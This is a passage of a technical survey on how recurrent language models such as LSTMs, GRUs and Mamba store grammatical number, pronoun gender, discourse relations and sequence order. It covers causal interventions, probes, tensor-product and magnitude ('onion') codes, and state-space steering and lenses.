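When a sentence contained one man and one woman, the network slightly favoured the subject's gender even though the object was nearer, so it was not just matching the last noun. The size of each contribution depends on how the method divides up the gates, where the two parts of the state interact. Jumelet and colleagues changed one of their conventions for this division after review, which altered the numbers but not the conclusions.

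De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, went on to change the pronoun in the same network. Their sentences had the form "The economist [verb] because he/she". They replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$\hat h = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ is 1 for the units to overwrite and 0 for the rest, and $b$ here holds the new values. They trained both to reverse the preferred pronoun while overwriting as few units as possible and leaving other predictions alone. Overwriting about six of the 1,300 units once, at the job title, reversed the preference in 96 per cent of cases. Overwriting about three units at every step reversed it in all of them. The same method applied to agreement found units 776 and 988 again, along with others that the earlier one-at-a-time ablation had missed.

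Overwriting a few units is enough to switch between "he" and "she", but this does not show that the network normally stores gender in those units. Many of the learned values were 1 or −1, outside the network's normal range, as in the sentiment experiment. Ten runs of the single-step search also selected ten different units in total, and only three of these appeared in every run. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units they overwrote at the job title only start the memory, and that other units or the cell state carry it to the pronoun.

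This is a causal test on a pronoun, but it doesn't test reference. Each sentence mentions only one person, so the intervention can change that person's apparent gender but can't change whom the pronoun refers to, for example by switching "she" from Clara to Ruth.

### Verbs that point to a cause

Readers can use some verbs to work out who a pronoun refers to when gender does not settle it. In "Sally frightened Mary because she", most English speakers take "she" to be Sally, but in "Sally feared Mary because she", they take it to be Mary. Linguists call this effect implicit causality because the verb suggests which person caused the event. The effect involves two discourse features, reference and cause.

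*Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2020) tests for the effect in 25 LSTMs, each with two layers of 400 units, and in TransformerXL and GPT-2 XL. The 6,888 test sentences each include one man and one woman and use one of 246 verbs for which an earlier study had measured people's preferences. If a model is sensitive to the verb, it should give "he" a higher probability after "the king frightened the queen because" than after "the king feared the queen because".

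In the LSTMs, the verb had no reliable effect on the surprisal of the pronoun (its negative log probability). Surprisal changed by 0.02 bits, or about 1.4 per cent in probability, and only for male subjects. The p-value was 0.02, above the study's threshold of 0.005, and Davis and van Schijndel treat the effect as spurious. TransformerXL responded to verbs that favour the subject but not to those that favour the object. GPT-2 XL responded to both, as people do.

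They also compared internal states in sentences where both people had the same gender, such as "The mother amused the girl because she". If the network linked "she" to the mother, its state at "she" should correlate more strongly with its state at "mother" than at "girl". The verb did not affect these correlations in the LSTMs and had a small effect in some layers of the transformers.

People also use implicit causality when they process syntax. After "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who", they accept "was", which makes the chef the one at fault, more readily than after "Anna studied with the chef of the aristocrats who". None of the models' predictions showed this effect. The transformers' internal states did reflect the difference between "scolded" and "studied with", but the LSTMs' did not. The LSTMs preferred agreement with the nearer noun, "aristocrats", in every sentence.

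Implicit causality therefore affected reference but not syntax in the transformers, and affected neither in the LSTMs. Training data alone cannot explain this difference, because TransformerXL learned from the same text as the LSTMs, although it was larger and had a bigger vocabulary.

The evidence from the LSTMs' states is weaker than the evidence from their predictions. Like the comparison of sentence vectors with parse trees, these correlations use whole vectors, and Davis and van Schijndel acknowledge that a better measure might find some effect of the verb. But if the LSTMs do encode which person caused the event, that information has little effect on the pronouns they predict. The result also concerns only one kind of discourse information, and in another study the same researchers found that some aspects of discourse structure did influence LSTMs' syntactic predictions.

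### Sentence order and discourse relations

Unlike pronouns, relations between whole sentences may have no visible word to predict. To test for these relations, Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) assembled a set of tasks called DiscoEval in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*. They turned each sentence into a vector and trained a simple classifier on the vectors. For ELMo, the two-way LSTM from the work on parse trees, the sentence vector was the average over all words and layers.

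Three tasks concern order and coherence. In the first, the classifier predicts where a displaced sentence belongs in a group of five. In the second, it predicts whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order. In the third, it predicts whether one of six sentences comes from a different text, which is the closest of these tasks to detecting a change of topic. Three more tasks use relations that annotators labelled, such as cause and contrast. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

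| Task | ELMo | BERT-large | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a displaced sentence | 47.8 | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Order of two sentences | 65.6 | 69.3 | 84.7 |
| Do six sentences belong together? | 60.7 | 59.6 | 87.0 |
| Relation, with its connecting word removed | 41.3 | 44.3 | – |
| Relation that had no connecting word | 41.8 | 43.6 | – |
| Relation in a tree covering the document | 57.5 | 59.1 | – |

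Guessing would give 20 per cent on the first task and about 50 per cent on the next two, so ELMo's vectors hold some information about order, though less than a person can get from the text. The transformer was only slightly better on these tasks.

Part of that information has little to do with relations between sentences, since an opening sentence is often recognisable without the sentences that follow it. With a GRU that Chen and colleagues trained themselves, a classifier that received only the displaced sentence placed it correctly 43.2 per cent of the time. Adding the other four sentences raised this to 47.3 per cent.

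DiscoEval also cannot show whether a recurrent state contains a relation between sentences, because its classifier receives a separate vector for each sentence and can compute the relation from them. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for good news and −1 for bad news, and that two sentences contrast when one is good and the other bad. The contrast is then $-x_1 x_2$, which no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce. For sentence pairs, DiscoEval's classifier also receives the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the two vectors, so a linear classifier could detect this contrast even though neither vector contains it.

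In the task with six sentences, accuracy depended on the classifier, which receives the six vectors side by side, without their products. With the GRU's vectors, a linear classifier scored 52.0 per cent, hardly better than guessing, while a classifier with a hidden layer of 2,000 units scored 61.0 per cent. Judging whether a sentence fits its neighbours requires comparing them, and the linear classifier could not do that.

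### Why discourse lacks a causal test

A literature search found no experiment on an LSTM or GRU that ablates or swaps part of the state to test whether it holds a pronoun's antecedent or the relation between two sentences. The intervention on "he" and "she" comes closest. The number units of the Wikipedia LSTM, by contrast, have passed such a test for grammatical number. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) ablated a group of ten LSTM units it calls integrators, which appeared to help predictions at the ends of sentences. But the end of a sentence is a much simpler feature than the sentence's relation to the next one.

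One obstacle is that the right answer is often open to dispute, unlike whether a verb is singular or plural. The annotated collections in DiscoEval use different sets of relations and divide up the text differently. In one collection, annotators had to supply missing connecting words themselves. In one example, a speaker says that investors gain confidence from being able to talk to his firm, and then that keeping up this dialogue is crucial. The annotators supplied "so" and labelled the relation a cause, but a reader could also take the second remark as the speaker's main point and the first as background. Even sentence order can be unclear. One person, tested for comparison, chose the right order for only 64 per cent of 50 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, a lower percentage than BERT-large.

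An experimenter also can't simply copy the value of a discourse feature from one text to another. A plural signal from one run makes sense in another because "plural" means the same in every sentence, but "she" may refer to Clara in one passage and someone else in the next. A swap would need two passages with the same people in the same roles that differ only in who "she" is. Changing "frightened" to "feared" comes close, but it also changes what happened.

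The last difficulty is that the effects on the next word are small. If replacing "frightened" with "feared" changes an LSTM's pronoun probabilities by 1.4 per cent, a perfect swap of the relevant part of the state should change them by at most about the same amount. By contrast, removing unit 776 almost halved agreement accuracy in the hardest plural sentences.

Redundancy can make an effect look even smaller. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single readable unit in a language model's feed-forward layer changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits), because many other units carried the same feature. It recommends removing whole directions instead. Doing this for a discourse feature in an LSTM would first require a probe that finds the feature's direction, and probes so far have mostly recovered gender, number and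 distance.

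## The order of items in a stored sequence

"Ruth lent Clara her van" and "Clara lent Ruth her van" contain the same words. To represent who borrowed the van, a network has to store which name came first as well as which names occurred. Grammar and discourse depend on order throughout, for example to distinguish a subject from an object or a cause from its effect.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. Its weak version covers only some features, and its strong version covers all of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, and Csordás and colleagues found one in small GRUs.

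Order is a good place to look for a counterexample because one common formal version of the hypothesis treats the state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the text. Such a sum ignores word order, so the two sentences about the van would produce the same state. A network could avoid this by using a separate vector for every word in every role, such as "Ruth as subject" and "Ruth as object". This code would still be linear, but it would need a very large number of vectors, and nothing the network learned about Ruth as a subject would carry over to Ruth as an object.

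### Multiplying items by positions

Smolensky proposed a more economical scheme in 1990, the tensor product representation. Every item has a vector $f$ and every position, or role, has a vector $r$. To place an item in a position, the scheme multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$, which gives a small grid of numbers. The grids for all the items are then added together:

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

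Take the sequence 5, 2, 4. Let the item vectors be (1, 0) for 5, (0, 1) for 2 and (1, 1) for 4, and let the position vectors be (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Item and position | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in first place | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 in second place | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 4 in third place | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |

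The sum preserves the order, because the sequence 2, 5, 4 would swap its two rows. Adding the first two numbers in each row and halving the result recovers the first item, giving (1, 0), the vector for 5. Halving their difference gives (0, 1), the vector for 2. Both operations are weighted sums, so the code is linear. This works as long as the state has room for the whole grid and the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

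In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested whether trained networks store sequences in this form. They trained GRUs to read up to six digits and then repeat, reverse or sort them. For each network, they fitted item vectors, position vectors and a final linear map so that the sum came as close as possible to the network's state after the last digit. They then gave the fitted sum to the network's own decoder in place of the real state, without further training. The table shows the share of sequences the decoder still got right, for several ways of defining position.

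| Task | Counted from the left | Counted from the right | Counted from both ends | Position ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The fit is very close for the two tasks that depend on order. For sorting, which does not, a sum without positions does almost as well as the others, so the network has apparently discarded most of the order.

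McCoy and colleagues found something similar in four networks that turn real sentences into vectors, including InferSent. They trained classifiers on the original vectors, then checked how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted sums. For SPINN, a network built in the shape of a parse tree, agreement on three tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase, averaged 74 per cent for sums without position and 76 per cent for sums that included positions in the tree. On a fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 58 per cent without position and 76 per cent with it. The four networks mostly stored which words occurred, probably because their training tasks rarely required more, though tests on carefully matched sentence pairs also showed some sensitivity to order.

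McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the states directly in a larger study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. To change the third letter of a stored list from Z to U, they subtracted the fitted vector for "Z in third place" and added the one for "U in third place". The GRUs then produced the edited list almost every time. The researchers also fitted the sums without any list that had C in third place, and the fit still worked on such lists far more often than chance. If the network had an unrelated code for each pair of letter and position, the fit could not have predicted the missing code. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) takes a related approach to counting tasks, examining how well simple programs with explicit variables describe what a network has learned.

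### Searching for a subspace at each position

If a network uses independent position vectors, each position has its own linear subspace, and an experimenter should be able to replace the item in one position without changing the others. Csordás and colleagues tried this on GRUs that read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeated them, with each output fed back as the next input. Networks with 64 units repeated 97 per cent of new sequences without an error, and those with 128 or more repeated nearly all of them.

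A subspace need not line up with particular units, so the experimenter does not know in advance what to swap. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. It rotates the state into new coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the units, swaps some of these coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-a)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + a\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, and $a$ is 1 for the coordinates that come from the second input and 0 for the others. In the two-unit example of a noun phrase, the right rotation would make 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 the first new coordinate. Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps have the predicted effect on the output, while the weights of the network under study stay fixed.

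In the version that Csordás and colleagues used, training also assigned each new coordinate to one position in the sequence or to none. Suppose the network has read "x d y c", and the experimenters replace what it stores for the first and third positions with what it stored for them in a run on "b q a r". If each position has its own subspace, the network should output "b d a c".

This worked in large networks and failed completely in small ones. Csordás and colleagues then tested whether the networks stored overlapping pairs of symbols. For "b d a c" the pairs are "bd", "da" and "ac". After producing "b", a network could find the pair that begins with "b" and output its second member. The table gives the accuracy of these swaps and of a third intervention based on magnitude.

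| What the intervention changes | 64 units | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one symbol | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspaces for pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symbol at a learned magnitude | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### Storing order as magnitude

The third intervention was based on how the update gates behaved. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different times, so each unit kept what it had received by then. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the same units on a smaller scale than the one before.

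Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion representation" because the network recovers the symbols by peeling off one layer at a time. In a network with two units, for example, the symbols could be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). If the network adds the first symbol at a scale of 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01, it stores the sequence B, A, D as (0.10, 0.99). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol whose direction best matches the state, subtracts that symbol at its scale, and continues with the remainder.

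| Step | State | Best match | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.99) | B | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.01) | A | (0.1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.01) | D | (0, −0.01) |

Two units can store all 64 three-symbol sequences this way, whereas giving each symbol a separate direction in each position would take 12 directions. The actual task has nine positions and 30 symbols, so that approach would take 270 directions, while a magnitude code needs only 30.

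The scales can be much closer together than in this example. Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. The later scales add up to less than 0.67, so together they cannot outweigh the first symbol, whose scale is 1. The model learned the task perfectly in all five runs. But the ninth symbol's scale is only 0.0007. In the 16-bit number format they also tried, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0007 to a unit's value near 1 would leave it unchanged. The GRUs still learned magnitude codes at this precision, perhaps because many units hold redundant copies.

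To test the idea causally, they replaced a symbol in position $j$ by adding a scaled difference to the state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (\hat{x} - x) \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The learned vectors $x$ and $\hat{x}$ represent the old and new symbols, and $s_j$ sets the scale for each unit at that position. The scale has four parameters, $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, each with one learned value per unit. With 64 units, the edited state produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy fell to 21 per cent. The formula's simplicity matters because an unrestricted non-linear map could make almost any test of this kind succeed.

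The intervention also worked in the largest networks, where every position has its own subspace, so its success alone does not show that a network uses a magnitude code. The formula gives each unit its own decay rate, so the intervention can imitate gates that close at different times. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that this intervention works and both kinds of subspace swap fail.

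### Why ordinary probes failed

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.01, and a multilayer probe, which can also compute non-linear functions, reached only 0.04. A probe that repeatedly found the largest symbol and subtracted it reached 0.97.

The two-unit example shows how the linear probe fails. Suppose the probe has to determine whether the second symbol is A or C. The second unit contains no information about this, and the first has the following values, ignoring the tiny contribution of the third symbol.

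| First symbol | First unit if the second symbol is A | First unit if the second symbol is C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B or D | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.9 | −1.1 |

As the value rises from −1.1 to 1.1, the answer alternates between C and A, as it did for the outer bracket in the one-unit stack. No single threshold separates the two. Subtracting the first symbol's value, once that symbol is known, leaves 0.1 or −0.1.

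A deep enough multilayer probe could in principle carry out the same steps without feeding each output back in, because the outputs are themselves computed from the state. It would have to fit up to nine rounds of matching and subtracting into a single pass. Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that decoding is impossible without feedback is therefore too strong, but the probes they trained did not learn to do it. A GRU probe reached 0.98 with feedback and 0.25 without it.

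Feedback also affects which code a network learns. 64-unit GRUs trained without receiving their own outputs still solved the task perfectly, but swapping pairs of symbols now worked 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.89. Since 64 units are enough for a largely linear code, lack of space cannot fully explain the magnitude code. Small GRUs learned that code when they were short of space and also had the feedback that makes it easy to read.

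### From random symbols to English words

Random symbols have no typical order, unlike the sounds of a language. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for a magnitude code in a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words, sound by sound. They trained it on the 30,000 most frequent words, written with 42 speech sounds.

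Momeni and colleagues measured how much each sound changed the network's state. The changes became smaller towards the end of the word, as a magnitude code predicts. This did not happen in untrained copies of the network, so the decline resulted from training. But the direction of the change also depended on position. The same sound pushed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. The researchers therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which each sound's direction rotates with position as its magnitude shrinks.

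To compare the codes, they edited the state to change one sound, for instance turning "ant" into "ast". The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended word.

| Intervention | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace for one position | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Subspaces for pairs of positions | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Magnitude | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Magnitude and rotation | 0.72 | 0.93 |

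The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the original magnitude formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage. Most of the gain came from the fourth sound onward, where the magnitudes are small and hard to tell apart. Editing the cell state alone worked almost as well as editing the whole state, while editing the hidden state alone never worked.

The scores depend on the decoder's learned biases as well as on the code. A decoder trained on English may turn a slightly wrong state into a familiar word, which makes a rough edit look exact. When both words were real, the magnitude and spiral interventions each succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, and even swapping single-position subspaces succeeded 57 per cent of the time. When Momeni and colleagues excluded invented words containing three-sound sequences that never occur in the training words, the spiral's accuracy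 on invented words rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

The spiral also suggests how the small and large GRUs might be related. Without rotation from one position to the next, only magnitude distinguishes the positions. If the rotation is large enough to make the directions perpendicular, each position has its own direction, and a linear probe can read it. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle grows with network size. They studied only one trained network, so the idea remains a conjecture.

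### Linear storage and linear reading

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that tensor products can also account for codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found. They trained 256-unit networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced the final states with fitted sums of item–position products, the decoders still got at least 99.9 per cent of the sequences right. Yet linear probes could not fully recover the sequences from the GRUs and LSTMs. In the GRU trained to reverse its input, a probe's accuracy depended strongly on the item's position.

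| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

This network outputs the sixth symbol first and the first symbol last. The symbols it outputs soonest are therefore the easiest to read, as one would expect if they were stored at the largest magnitudes. Zhang and McCoy did not test directly for a magnitude code, and their networks were four times the size of the 64-unit GRUs.

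However, the algebra supports their argument. If the position vectors are just the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum of products is exactly the two-unit magnitude code. Each symbol still makes its own additive contribution to the state, but the position vectors are not independent. Each is a multiple of the others, so a weighted sum cannot separate the positions.

A network can store features by addition without making them linearly readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats additive storage and linear readability as separate parts of the hypothesis. The magnitude code satisfies only the first. It counts as non-linear here because no fixed direction or subspace isolates the second symbol regardless of what the other symbols are.

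The linear probe recovered almost nothing from the states of the 64-unit GRUs, yet the network itself could decode those states 97 per cent of the time, so a failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent. It does not prove that the code is non-linear either, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give an example from a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data whenever they make a claim about linearity.

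### Could grammar use a magnitude code?

Csordás and colleagues note that a magnitude code suits a sequence that the network will need in order or in reverse order, but cannot provide access to arbitrary items. Most grammar requires access to arbitrary items. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the network has to use the grammatical number of "keys" at the verb, without first producing and subtracting the words around it. The number units in the Wikipedia LSTM make this possible by storing grammatical number so that a weighted sum can recover it at any step.

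Nested agreement is a possible exception, because the verbs arrive in the reverse order of their subjects. Each verb could signal the network to remove its subject and expose the next one. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues found a "fractal-like" code that looks much like a magnitude code in an LSTM trained on nested agreement. But they did not edit the code to see whether the verbs changed, and the LSTM was trained on an artificial language where it only had to store singular and plural, so the finding is not evidence that networks trained on ordinary text keep their syntax this way.

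## Mamba and other recent recurrent language models

The Wikipedia LSTM with the number units has 1,300 units in two layers, few enough to remove one at a time. The Mamba-2 model that Wang and Reid studied has 2.7 billion parameters and 64 layers, each with its own recurrent state. Researchers have mostly studied such models with tools from transformer research, and have looked for names, facts and intermediate answers more often than for grammar.

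### The state-space update

As in a transformer, every layer of a Mamba model reads a vector from the residual stream and adds its output back. Information passes between tokens only inside the layers, through the recurrent state and a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Researchers can therefore look for a feature in the residual stream at a given token or in the state that each layer carries to the next token.

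Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out the full update. For one channel of a layer, it has the form

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t \lambda} \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input, a single number, and $h_t$ is the short list of numbers that the channel carries forward (16 in the smallest Mamba). The decay rates $\lambda$ and the weight $D$ are fixed after training. The layer recomputes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its input at every token.

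The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new input is written. With a decay rate of 1, a step of 0.001 keeps 99.9 per cent of the old value and adds almost nothing, while a step of 3 keeps 5 per cent and writes the new input strongly. An LSTM uses separate forget and input gates to do this. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) mentions earlier work that compares the step size to LSTM gates.

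A more important difference is that a Mamba layer's state cannot affect the layer's step size. A single layer therefore cannot contain a circuit like the one in the Wikipedia LSTM, where unit 1150 controls the gates of the number units beside it. In Mamba, such a signal would have to come from a lower layer through the residual stream. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) describes a successor to the LSTM that has the same limitation. Its cell state is a matrix, and its recurrence is linear, which allows it to process text in chunks.

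The linear update also makes the effects of edits easier to track. If an experimenter changes a Mamba state and the layer's later inputs stay the same, the difference between the edited and unedited states shrinks by a known multiplier at each token. In an LSTM, the edit would also change the gates, which would change what the network stores next.

Reading works differently too. An LSTM's output gate scales each cell separately, whereas $C_t$ takes a weighted sum of a channel's numbers, with weights that change from token to token. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses this to explain how a Mamba layer could look up earlier text. Leaving out the decay, the states of all the channels together form a grid of numbers:

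$$h_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau B_\tau^\top \qquad h_t C_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,(B_\tau^\top C_t)$$

Each earlier token contributes its content $x_\tau$ multiplied by a key $B_\tau$. If the query $C_t$ matches one key and is nearly perpendicular to the others, the sum returns the content stored with that key. This is the tensor product scheme with keys in place of positions. Each number in the grid mixes contributions from many tokens, so plotting individual units is less promising here than in an LSTM. In Mamba-2, all the units in a head share one multiplier, so the decay doesn't distinguish one unit from another either.

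### Steering and stored names

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested whether several interpretability tools for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. One was the tuned lens, which trains a linear map plus a constant for each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream after that layer. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

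They also steered the models by averaging the residual stream over answers that showed a behaviour, subtracting the average over answers that did not, and adding a multiple of the difference while the model ran. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering the recurrent state in the same way also worked. Steering both at once had a slightly larger effect, but less than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

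In one demonstration, Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states that followed "Use French" and "Write in English". They added half of it to an RWKV model's state once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. Like the sentiment of a review, the language of a reply applies to the whole text, so one fixed vector can represent it. They show only a few such stories and do not give a success rate.

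Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a task closer to reference. In a typical prompt to a 370-million-parameter Mamba, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office. The next sentence breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", and the right continuation is "Lucas". The model completed about 96 per cent of the prompts correctly. To find which layers moved information about the names between tokens, the researchers replaced each layer's inputs with those from a prompt with different names, then restored the original inputs one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90 per cent. Layer 39, out of 48, was in every minimal set of layers they found.

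The convolution in this layer shifts each name one position forward before it enters the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could replace one output name with another by editing the input to the state update with averages taken from other prompts. The averages differed for the first and second mention of a name. The researchers conclude that the layer stores names linearly, with separate codes for the two sentences.

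This experiment intervenes on what a recurrent layer stores about people in a text. But the name edits changed what entered the state rather than the state itself, so linear storage remains an inference. The task is also easier than finding an antecedent, because the right answer is the only name that occurs once. The model doesn't need to represent who gave what to whom, and it could pass this test but still be unable to resolve whether "she" refers to Ruth or Clara.

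### Turning a state into words

The Jacobian lens that Wang and Reid use does not need a guess about which feature to look for. It relies on derivatives, which measure how much a small change in each number of the state would change the model's final residual stream, at the current token and later ones. Averaging these over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts gives a matrix for each layer:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z}{\partial s}\right]$$

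where $s$ is the layer's state and $z$ is the sum of the final residual vectors. Multiplying a new state by $J$ gives a vector that the model's own output layer can turn into a ranking of the vocabulary. Apart from a common rescaling, each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. When the lens recovers a word, it has therefore found a linear code for it, and without any training on labelled examples.

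Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea. In "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", one such idea is Seattle. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer on the words "its northern border", then returned at the last token. The pattern did not hold for a question about the month with emerald as its birthstone, where "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never entered the state lens's top 100.

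The table gives Mamba-2's results on six families of tasks. A score of 1 means the lens always ranked the intermediate word first in at least one layer, and 0 means it never ranked the word in the top 100. The control shuffles the coordinates of the state before applying the lens.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
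| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all six families in Mamba-2, on five in Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four in a second version of Mamba-3. A study of only the residual stream would have missed much of the information these models carry forward.

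None of the six families tests syntax or discourse relations. Order of operations comes closest, since it concerns the structure of an expression, but that test uses the lens to find an intermediate result rather than the structure. The lens is also poorly suited to grammar because it describes a state by the words that the state makes more likely, and no single word stands for "the main verb is still to come". A plural subject might raise the ranking of many plural verbs at once, which this scoring would not count.

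The lens directions can also steer the model. To move a state $s$ from one concept to another, Wang and Reid compute

$$s' = s + |s \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions for the old and new words, scaled to length one. The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes towards the new word. In one test, the model had to name a country, and they tried to change its answer from Canada to Brazil. In a harder test, they changed an unstated intermediate, such as Brazil to Mexico, and checked whether the model gave the answer that follows from it, in this case Spanish. The table gives results for edits to the recurrent state alone.

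| Model | New word among the top five answers | Correct new answer in two steps | Same answer without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Edits along random directions almost never worked in the first test, so the lens directions affect the model's output, but edits along them rarely redirect its reasoning. With the stronger edits, the model often output the new intermediate, such as "Mexico", instead of the answer that depends on it. In Mamba-3, editing the residual stream as well as the state reduced the number of successes from 16 to zero.

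An ablation gave an even weaker result. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from the states of Mamba-2's middle layers, and the model still gave all 37 of the answers it had originally got right. After similar removals from the residual stream, it gave 22 of them. The model may hold other copies of the same information, or it may not use these directions for the task. Either way, a concept can be readable from a direction in the state, and that direction can even steer the output, without the model depending on it.

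### Retrieval in a few heads

A model has to find stored information as well as hold it. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) located where transformers and state-space models do this. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which the model must answer with the letter of the right option. They removed layers from the end of each model until they had a minimal version that could still do the task, then removed individual heads from its last two layers.

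In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, two heads were enough to retrieve the right option in a multiple-choice question. One collects information about each option at the line break that ends it, and the other uses these summaries to retrieve the right option. The minimal model scored 66 per cent with both heads and about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, when either was removed. Its scores hardly changed on tests that do not require a letter as the answer, so the heads help the model retrieve the option rather than supply the knowledge needed to answer.

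State-space models use the same two steps, but their heads are less precise and spread weight onto neighbouring tokens. They also need more heads or channels. The transformer reached 98 per cent of its full score with one retrieving head. A Mamba-2 model needed two heads to reach 95 per cent, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-1 model, needed four channels to reach 86 per cent (a score of 52.26).

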